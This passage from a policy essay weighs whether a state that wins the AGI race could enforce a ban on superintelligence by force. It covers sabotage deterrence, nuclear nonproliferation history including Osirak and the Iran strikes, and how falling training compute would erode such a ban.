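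Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can stop a project. Developers track training closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it might have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, which slows the projects without stopping them. A delay won't make a state give up if it believes superintelligence will bring it world domination. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten things it values more than data centres, which makes a wider war more likely.

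Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, find that most of the features that make nuclear deterrence stable are missing or doubtful in the case of AI sabotage. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody knows how much AI progress would warrant sabotage. The victim of a cyberattack may not be able to tell who was responsible. And a threat of sabotage may fail because the other side can threaten something worse in return. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would have to weigh the danger of an American superintelligence against that of nuclear retaliation, which it already understands.

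Three RAND researchers reached a similar view in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), their commentary on the proposal. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. Mazarr later restated these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

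These objections are strong reasons to doubt that MAIM would produce a stable peace, but they are less reassuring to a leader worried about being attacked. Rivals might not need to destroy hundreds of sites if damaging the largest ones would delay the leader by six months, and Delaney thinks computing hardware is currently centralised enough to be fairly easy to sabotage. A vague trigger could also make war more likely, because the leader might cross a line it didn't know was there. Delaney points out that Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO allies would never shoot down its aircraft, even though NATO has never said exactly what would make them do so. But NATO and Russia have had decades to learn each other's habits.

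The proposal's defenders have answered some of this. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one argues that states can clarify their red lines over time through official or unofficial talks. The commenter also counts stealing a rival's model as a form of sabotage, since theft closes the gap that makes the rival dangerous. Theft would be much less likely than a missile strike to start a war. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* disputes the idea that governments will lack the foresight to act. It adds that even allies would have reason to be alarmed if a country let AI systems design their successors with almost no human oversight, because they too would suffer if that country lost control.

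### When a preventive attack is likely

RAND has also studied preventive attack without assuming that MAIM is correct. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which a state might use force because of AGI and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms.

In their account, a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival and believes that force can prevent the shift with acceptable losses. The risk of attack therefore depends on the size and nature of the shift, how well the available methods of attack would work, how much the state would lose by using them, and whether it thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power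 quickly, and think the first country to build it will stay ahead.

Advocates of racing are trying to spread those beliefs. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems obviously right but may also make them readier to attack. Amodei and Aschenbrenner have been saying for two years that the loser could be helpless, in public essays that officials in Beijing can read.

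Burdette and Demelash's most important finding for a would-be enforcer is that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A country that already has AGI no longer has to guess what AGI can do, and it may have better weapons and defences than its target. It also knows that it will lose its monopoly if a rival catches up. The most likely attacker may therefore be the enforcer itself.

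### War over the ban

A winner that had perfect defences and could disarm everyone at once would have little to fear from enforcing a ban. Otherwise, it would be using or threatening force against states that could still destroy some of its cities. China is the most obvious of these states, but Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason to sabotage a leader, since it has no hope of catching up in AI. Russia also has a far larger nuclear arsenal than China.

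The arguments against MAIM apply to the enforcer too. Racers can argue that China couldn't stop an American project because cyberattacks and strikes only delay a determined nuclear power. But then the United States would also have trouble stopping a Chinese project, as happens in the AI Futures Project's Plan B. Racers have to explain why sabotage would work so much better for the enforcer. The natural answer is that the enforcer would have a superintelligence to plan its attacks and defend its data centres. That could be true eventually, but the United States would have to survive until then and start enforcement before China had a comparable system.

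The risk would also recur with each confrontation over the ban. If each had a 2% chance of turning into nuclear war, twenty would carry a combined risk of about 33%. The true risk per confrontation might be far lower, and might fall as the enforcer grew stronger. But the enforcer would have to succeed in more than one crisis, because the ban has to hold against every new government and every new attempt to evade it.

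An enforcer could reduce the number of crises by drawing its red lines early. Abecassis recommends this for any attempt to deter dangerous AI. States would restrict the factories that make advanced chips, or the concentration of chips in large data centres, rather than wait for automated research, which is much harder for outsiders to observe. Everyone would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI. An enforcer that kept its own data centres while closing everyone else's would probably meet more resistance than a group of states that all accepted the limit.

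### The racers' replies

The simplest argument against expecting an attack is that rivals won't believe in the danger until it is too late. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop a project that seems harmless. Delaney reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore misjudge American progress even if its spies reported it accurately.

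This may well prevent an early attack, but it is a less reliable guide to what happens once the leader's AI systems are plainly building their own successors. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would be most likely then, and they recall that the United States ran a serious risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. War games are weak evidence because they show what players think leaders would do, but they at least count against the idea that nobody would consider attacking. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also make an attack on data centres more likely, since it would be a smaller step for countries that are already fighting.

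Aschenbrenner and Amodei rely on a generous offer. In the calculation above, such an offer lowers d, and it could do so even if China only half believed it. The offer would be more believable if China received some benefits early, or kept something the winner valued and could not easily seize.

Other racers rely on secrecy or speed, so that rivals either don't know about the project or have little time to attack it. In her chapter for the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states can easily misjudge one another. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, answers that fast races already make companies careless about safety, and that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its nuclear deterrent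 is about to fail. Both could be right, since a shorter race leaves less time for misjudgement but also for alignment.

Whether rivals would attack also depends on how fast AI improves. Delaney observes that a very fast intelligence explosion could take China by surprise, while a slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. At a pace between these, over months or years, China would have time to see the danger and act. Much of the case for racing assumes a pace in that middle range.

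The leader could also try to deter the attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States threatens massive retaliation, protects its data centres and makes it hard for outsiders to judge its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks agreed red lines and limits on escalation.

### Replies that undercut each other

A racer can't use all of these replies at once. An offer to the losing side works only if China understands that it is losing, and then disbelief no longer protects the United States. Secrecy conflicts with the offer for the same reason. If the United States hides its progress and then reveals it to start negotiations, it gives China a reason to attack and perhaps its last chance to do so. Revealing it would be safe only if the United States could already defeat an attack, in which case it wouldn't need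 the offer to prevent one.

Security creates a similar problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that spies could help rivals keep up with the American project, but that keeping spies out would give rivals more reason to use force. Moving the work into a few heavily guarded sites might keep spies out, but an attacker would then need to hit fewer targets. In his chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller divides the ways to avert an attack into making it fail, threatening to punish it, and reassuring the rival so that it has less reason to attack. A state can combine them, but underground data centres and threats of retaliation will make its assurances of goodwill less convincing. Transparency would make those assurances more convincing, but it would also make the data centres easier to hit.

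Two combinations are fairly consistent. A leader could rely on its rivals' disbelief, secrecy and speed, and accept that it would have little time for alignment and no settlement with them. Or it could make China a generous offer and let China see and influence what it was doing. The second comes close to a negotiated halt, because the surest way to convince China that the winner won't abuse its power is to stop before anyone has that power.

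In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favor preparing for the danger over trying to win or slow the race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. If both sides could survive being behind for a while, each would have less reason to attack. But a country that plans to enforce nonproliferation needs its rivals to be unable to resist, so it could not want them to become resilient too.

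### What evidence would help

Abecassis asks why states haven't gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects, if they expect superintelligence to decide who rules. Their restraint could mean that they don't believe it, that they think they can catch up, or that they fear retaliation. Only fear of retaliation would be likely to keep restraining them as the leader pulled further ahead. Chinese planning documents would help show which explanation is right, as would private talks in which officials explained what they would regard as a bid for dominance. A public Chinese warning that named a particular kind of AI project would be strong evidence that disbelief doesn't explain China's restraint.

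The effect of sabotage is easier to study. Developers could measure how long a large training run takes to recover from accidental damage or a simulated attack, and how much work they could move to other sites. A limited attack would gain China little if recovery took days, but a single attack could erase the leader's whole advantage if recovery took six months. Past strikes on nuclear programmes also offer some evidence of how long attacks delay a programme, though most were against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

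Governments could make an offer to find out whether it would remove the motive to attack, preferably while neither side is close to winning. Even if China refused now, it might accept later, and serious negotiations would reveal which assurances it valued. The hardest thing to predict is whether either government would back down after an attack. Leaders may not know themselves, and each government has a reason to claim that it wouldn't.

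## What the nuclear record shows about stopping others by force

Governments faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. It feared what would happen when the Soviet Union got one and offered a plan to keep it from doing so. Since then, several states have bombed other countries' nuclear plants or come close to doing so.

### The American monopoly

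According to declassified government figures, the United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The early bombs weighed about five tons each, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. As late as 1948, only about thirty American bombers could carry them.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. It would also share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Baruch had added swift punishment for violators to the plan he inherited from the State Department. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over such punishment, so the Soviet Union could not have blocked a punishment aimed at itself. The United States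 would destroy its bombs only after the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. It proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and it refused to give up the veto. For Moscow, the plan would have meant opening Soviet territory to inspectors who answered to a body in which America's friends had a majority. The Soviet Union would also have had to stop its work while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would still have known how to make more after destroying them. When the UN commission voted in December 1946, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

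In 1946 the United States had a nuclear monopoly and offered to share the benefits, but the Soviet Union still refused. This is probably the nearest historical test of Aschenbrenner's offer. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima, which is what Gwern expects China to do. A supporter of racing can answer that a few bombs did not amount to a decisive strategic advantage, and that Stalin would have been more accommodating if they had. That is a fair answer, but it means an enforcer would have to be much further ahead than the United States was in 1946 before it could expect a different reply.

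Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unallied country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In the following years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. He thought Moscow would probably give in, but was prepared for war if it didn't. His proposal closely resembles the strategy of winning the AGI race to enforce nonproliferation, and like many of that strategy's supporters today, he mainly feared the weapon itself. John von Neumann was blunter, but his best-known remark, that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow he would ask why not today, dates from around 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested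 a bomb.

Washington never came close to launching a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, partly for military reasons. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep its army out of Western Europe. The United States also had poor information about where the Soviet atomic plants were, and it thought it had plenty of time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and the device was nearly a copy of the Nagasaki bomb.

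President Truman also did not want to start a war, and more bombs would not have changed that. He said publicly in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Russell's threat would have needed a government willing to carry it out.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes since 1941

Later governments were more willing to use force, though nearly always against countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities or materials of such countries. Most took place during wars that had started for other reasons.

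Attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed results. In 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that supplied heavy water to Germany's atomic project, and delayed production by a few months. In 1991 the United States badly damaged some Iraqi plants, but many bombs missed, and other sites survived partly because the Americans didn't know about them. Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor is probably the strongest example in favor of force. Syria had a single reactor, which wasn't yet running. After the raid it bulldozed the remains, and few leaders complained. Fuhrmann points out that the programs in Syria in 2007 and Iraq in 1981 each depended on one main plant, and that neither country was about to build a bomb.

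He also lists attacks that governments planned and then dropped. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. President Kennedy's advisers considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs into China, or using tactical nuclear weapons against its atomic plants. In 1994, according to then defence secretary William Perry, the United States was ready to risk war over North Korea's programme, but it settled for a deal that lasted only a few years. China and North Korea now have nuclear weapons.

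In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested which features of the two countries predicted these cases. A history of violent conflict between them was a strong predictor, with an estimated effect about 2.8 times its standard error. Another team later got the same figure from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't show that the cases were well chosen.

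More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no support for the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks. States accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. This seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's own case histories, in which the United States spared China and North Korea partly because the consequences of an attack would have been too severe. Both could be true if the threat determines whether a government starts planning an attack and the expected consequences determine whether it goes ahead. The study suggests that leaders who believe a rival's superintelligence would endanger them may well attack despite the risks. But it covers attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, so it offers little evidence of how a government would treat China or Russia.

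There is very little evidence on attacks against nuclear-armed states. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities but did not. Libya wanted to attack Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1981 but could not find a partner. Fuhrmann records only one such attack, in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona and missed by a wide margin. No state has ever forced a nuclear power to give up its arsenal by attacking it.

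States have also used force selectively. All the strikes on countries without nuclear weapons hit undemocratic ones, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built a bomb. Fuhrmann calls an American attack on Britain's programme in the early 1950s unthinkable. Sparing allies made sense if the worry was a nuclear attack on America. But an ally that lost control of a superintelligence could do as much harm as an enemy, so an enforcer unwilling to attack its allies would need another way to stop them from building one.

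### Osirak

Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the usual example of a preventive attack that worked. The attack was a single air raid that killed eleven people, and Iraq never completed a bomb.

Iraqi sources that became available much later give a different picture. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses them and finds that Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981, only a reactor that might one day have contributed to one. The raid prompted Iraq to start a weapons programme in secret, but losing the reactor forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb.

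After Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear research site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. His programme ended because he invaded Kuwait, which led to a war and then to years of intrusive inspections. If he had not invaded, people might now remember the raid as the reason Iraq got the bomb. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this sort of outcome the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

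It is hard to know how far to generalise from this. Nobody knows what Iraq would have done with the reactor, and Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, so the raid may have achieved less than it seems. Braut-Hegghammer concludes more cautiously in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the same research, that a precise attack may halt a programme temporarily, but that attacking a country with advanced nuclear skills may increase the danger. It may also drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

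### Iran since June 2025

The strikes on Iran are the largest recent test of force, and the attackers had about as much military superiority as any state could hope for. In 12 days of bombing in June 2025, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that a first, low-confidence American assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at "maybe a few months". President Trump rejected this and insisted the strikes had obliterated the programme.

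Later estimates fall between these. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months if it chose to. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, so the strikes added about six months. A much longer war began on 28 February 2026. The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reported that the estimate had not changed two months into that war. This was partly because American forces were mostly attacking conventional targets, and perhaps also because few major nuclear targets remained that bombs could safely destroy.

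The true delay could be longer. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks this makes it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. Iran has also lost air defences that would protect a future attempt to build a weapon. But in August, Richard Nephew, a former American official, estimated in Jacobson's *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran's 'essential denuclearization'* (2026) that Iran could probably produce a bomb in a couple of years even if it had to start again from nothing, because of what it has learned.

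Outsiders know much less about Iran's nuclear program than they did before the bombing. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, still had no access to the bombed sites and could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Since June 2025 it had inspected only the power station at Bushehr. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan. They had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters'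 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran still says it is committed to its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but its members of parliament have debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard quoted by Jacobson, thinks Iran is probably more motivated than ever to get a bomb. He also thinks an agreement with tight limits and thorough inspections would reduce the risk most, but is now highly unlikely.

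An earlier agreement of that kind, the 2015 deal, lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The comparison is rough because the recent estimates also include the time needed to build the weapon. Still, the deal seems to have gained at least as much time as the bombing did, and inspectors could see what Iran was doing. Its weakness was that one president could abandon it, as Trump did in 2018.

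A six-month delay would matter more in an AI race than in a decades-long nuclear programme, because it would roughly double the present American lead over China. But an enforcer wants its rivals to stop for good. If each attack delayed a rival by six months, the enforcer would have to attack about twice a year, and the rival would learn from each attack what to hide.

### How most states stopped short

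In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. By common counts, about thirty states have at least seriously explored building nuclear weapons, and only ten built a bomb of their own, including South Africa, which later dismantled its small arsenal. So about twenty stopped before building one, nearly all without anyone attacking them.

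The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, is part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their civilian plants. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five members that already had weapons promise to negotiate disarmament. Alliances explain much of the rest. The United States protected West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to want a bomb. When it discovered secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, it could threaten to withdraw its protection, and both gave up their programmes.

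The treaty does not fully explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. Many of its members never wanted a bomb and gave up little by joining. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built theirs, North Korea signed and then left, and Iraq ran a secret programme while a member in good standing. A country that refused inspections could also expect sanctions and occasionally bombing, so the record does not show that bargains work without force behind them. Force was useful mostly against a few weak states, within an arrangement that most other states accepted.

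Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear nonproliferation regime as his precedent, but the order of events supports his opponents more than him. The United States tried to create such a regime in 1946, while it had a nuclear monopoly, and failed. The Nonproliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, when the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other. They drafted it together because neither wanted more nuclear powers. That looks more like Plan A, in which two rivals limit everyone including themselves, than like terms imposed by a winner. The likeness isn't perfect, since the two superpowers kept their own weapons and went on building more.

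### Where AI differs from the bomb

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence is that a bomb doesn't help anyone build better bombs. America's monopoly gave it a few years to enlarge its stockpile, but the stockpile didn't speed up American physics. In an intelligence explosion, a country four years behind might never catch up. Soon after its first test in 1949, the Soviet Union could threaten the United States with a handful of weapons, though the United States had far more. If a country with a later and weaker superintelligence could threaten the leader in the same way, the nuclear record is a good guide. If it couldn't, a monopoly on superintelligence would be worth far more than Truman's nuclear monopoly, and the leader would be more tempted to use it and its rivals to resist it.

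AI is also harder to find than a nuclear weapons programme. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium, and producing the material usually takes large, distinctive plants. Even so, inspectors have lost track of enough uranium for ten bombs in a country that two of the world's best intelligence services watch closely. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A copy of a trained model can cross a border in seconds. Large data centres are at least as visible as enrichment plants, so the nuclear comparison is closest while dangerous AI needs them.

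The states that the enforcer wants to stop would also have different motives. A government that feared losing control of its own superintelligence would have a reason to abstain that Stalin never had. But the nuclear treaty could offer countries power stations in place of bombs, even though the two technologies are not fully separate. The AI system that cures diseases may be the same one that designs weapons, so a country might feel it was giving up much more by abstaining.

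Supporters of racing can argue that a superintelligent enforcer would have means no state has had. It might find every hidden plant, disable equipment without killing anyone, or design inspections that reveal only violations. Much of what went wrong in Iraq and Iran came from poor information and bombs that couldn't reach their targets, and superintelligence could plausibly fix both. But a superintelligence that good at verification would also make a negotiated ban much easier to check. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and help states make binding promises.

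A government with better technology might still decline to use it against a rival. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world for four years and was unwilling to threaten war to stop the Soviet Union from building one. An enforcer with a superintelligence might find the decision easier if it could act without bloodshed. If it still had to risk even a few of its own cities, Truman's choice is some evidence that it would let the rival go ahead.

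## How long a ban could hold as AI gets cheaper to build

Even an enforcer willing to use force would find a ban on superintelligence harder to maintain every year, because developers keep finding ways to train an AI of a given ability with less compute, and chip makers keep making compute cheaper. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in this respect, since a bomb still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, as it did in 1945. Enforcement of an AI ban might start with closing a few huge data centres but eventually require monitoring every gaming computer.

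### How the compute requirement shrinks

Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes C₀ operations when the ban begins, and that better methods divide this number by k every year. After t years, the training takes

C(t) = C₀ / kᵗ

The largest training runs have probably now exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If C₀ is 10²⁶ operations and k is 3, ten years of progress divide the requirement by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations. At the start, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need nearly four months to meet the requirement. Ten years later, a single H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2025, could meet it in about twenty days.

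Cheaper hardware lets a group buy more operations for the same money, though it doesn't change the number a training run needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, so with k at 3 the cost of training falls 3.9-fold a year. Ten years later, a run that first cost $100 million would cost about $1,700 with better methods alone, and about $120 with cheaper hardware as well, which almost anyone who knew how to do the run could afford.

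The result depends heavily on k. In the table, C₀ is again 10²⁶. The last column gives the time until 10²² operations are enough, which is about what sixteen H100s can do in a week.

| k | Operations needed after 5 years | After 10 years | Years until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 23 |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 8.4 |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10¹⁶ | 4 |
| 60 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 2.2 |

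The high rates can't last. If k stayed at 10 for ten years, a single H100 could then do the whole training run in ten seconds, which is hard to believe. But four years at that rate would be enough to put the ban at risk.

Nobody knows the right starting figure either. Models trained with about 10²⁶ operations aren't superintelligent, so a superintelligence built with present methods may need far more. If it needs 10²⁸, the ban holds 4.2 years longer when k is 3 and two years longer when k is 10.

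### Estimates of k

The usual figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers only pre-training, the first phase of training, for models from 2012 to 2023. Developers now also get large gains from post-training, in which a model learns, for example, to reason before it answers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that Anthropic has informally estimated that these gains add another factor of 3 a year. Together, the two factors would make k about 9.

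MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, finding that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. It bases this on models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a known level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offered a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

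The range is so wide because the data are poor. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before researchers can measure a long trend on them. Some researchers draw a line through results from a handful of models, which has occasionally given estimates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model that assumes every laboratory's methods are equally good at any given time. That assumption is false and could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

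MIRI's kind of measurement is probably the most relevant to a ban, because a late builder would be trying to match what others had already done. But latecomers often catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. A hidden group could do this only if it had access to such outputs. An enforcer that shared its AI with the world, as most versions of the bargain require, might therefore help people evade the ban.

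AI that does AI research could raise k too. If methods improve twice as fast, a year brings what used to be two years of progress, so k is squared, from 3 to 9. If they improve three times as fast, k rises to 27. Cotra estimated that methods at Anthropic are now improving two to three times as fast as before, but Anthropic has enormous amounts of compute and a hidden group would have very little.

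### Whether a ban would slow the decline

A ban on large experiments might reduce k, because some methods help much more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same performance at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, it would need more than 20,000 times less.

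Most of that saving came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Much of the apparently steady progress in methods may therefore come from a few inventions whose benefit grows as budgets rise. If a ban held budgets down, that benefit would stop growing. A small hidden project would also get less out of known methods than the usual estimates of k imply, and researchers would struggle to learn which new methods work at scale.

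The evidence for this is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A limit on the size of experiments would not stop people from preparing better data.

Barnett and Scher give other reasons why illegal research might slow down. Good ideas may become harder to find, laboratories may keep their discoveries secret for so long that public knowledge falls far behind, and people working in hiding may lack chips and other resources. If these obstacles cut k from 3 to 1.5, the time in the table's last column would rise from about eight years to 23. But nobody can measure k under a ban until one exists, and methods already published will stay known.

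### The cost of using AI

The price of using AI is falling even faster than the cost of training it, by most estimates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes research for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

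Neither figure can be used as k. Both measure what it costs to run a finished model, which also depends on competition, chip prices and how much money companies are willing to lose. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware reduced the earlier study's estimate to about 3-fold a year.

Once a dangerous model exists, the cost of running it matters to an enforcer. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A government that deletes a model can't prove it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, or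 a model that could do the research needed to build one.

Winning first rules this out, because the winner has to train the dangerous model to enforce the ban. A thief who copied it would not need a training run, so compute caps and the slow fall of C(t) would no longer offer protection. The enforcer would have to guard its model for as long as the ban lasted, while the hardware needed to run a stolen copy kept getting cheaper. By the end of 2025, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

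### Who gains when compute goes further

Cheaper training helps the leader as well as those behind it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, which lets anyone with a given amount of compute reach a higher level than before. The leader has the most compute, so it will usually be the first to reach a new dangerous capability and will then have some time to prepare before others get there.

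Suppose the leader has 1,000 times as much compute as a small state, and k is 3 for both. The small state can match the leader's present AI after 6.3 years. By then the leader's methods have also improved 1,000-fold, so it still has 1,000 times as much effective compute. The small state is no closer to overtaking the leader, but if the leader's present AI could already design a plague, the small state could have an AI that can do the same after 6.3 years.

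An enforcer has one advantage over a negotiated halt, which is that it can stay ahead of secret projects by continuing to improve its own AI. Under a halt, law-abiding countries give up the performance effect (more capable AI from the same resources), while rule-breakers still benefit from the access effect (the same capability from fewer resources). Their secret projects get closer to the frontier every year because the frontier has stopped moving. However, an enforcer that keeps improving its AI has to align a series of increasingly powerful systems, and each new method it discovers could leak and speed up the people it is trying to stop.

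### What lasting enforcement would require

MIRI has worked out in unusual detail how a ban could operate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. A winner of the AGI race imposing a ban by itself would need to control much the same things as the treaty does.

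The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art when the draft was written. Developers could train existing models further with at most 10²³ operations. Any training above 10²² operations would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list.

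To enforce these caps, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors would check what those chips were doing and track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Tracking new chips is feasible because one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them.

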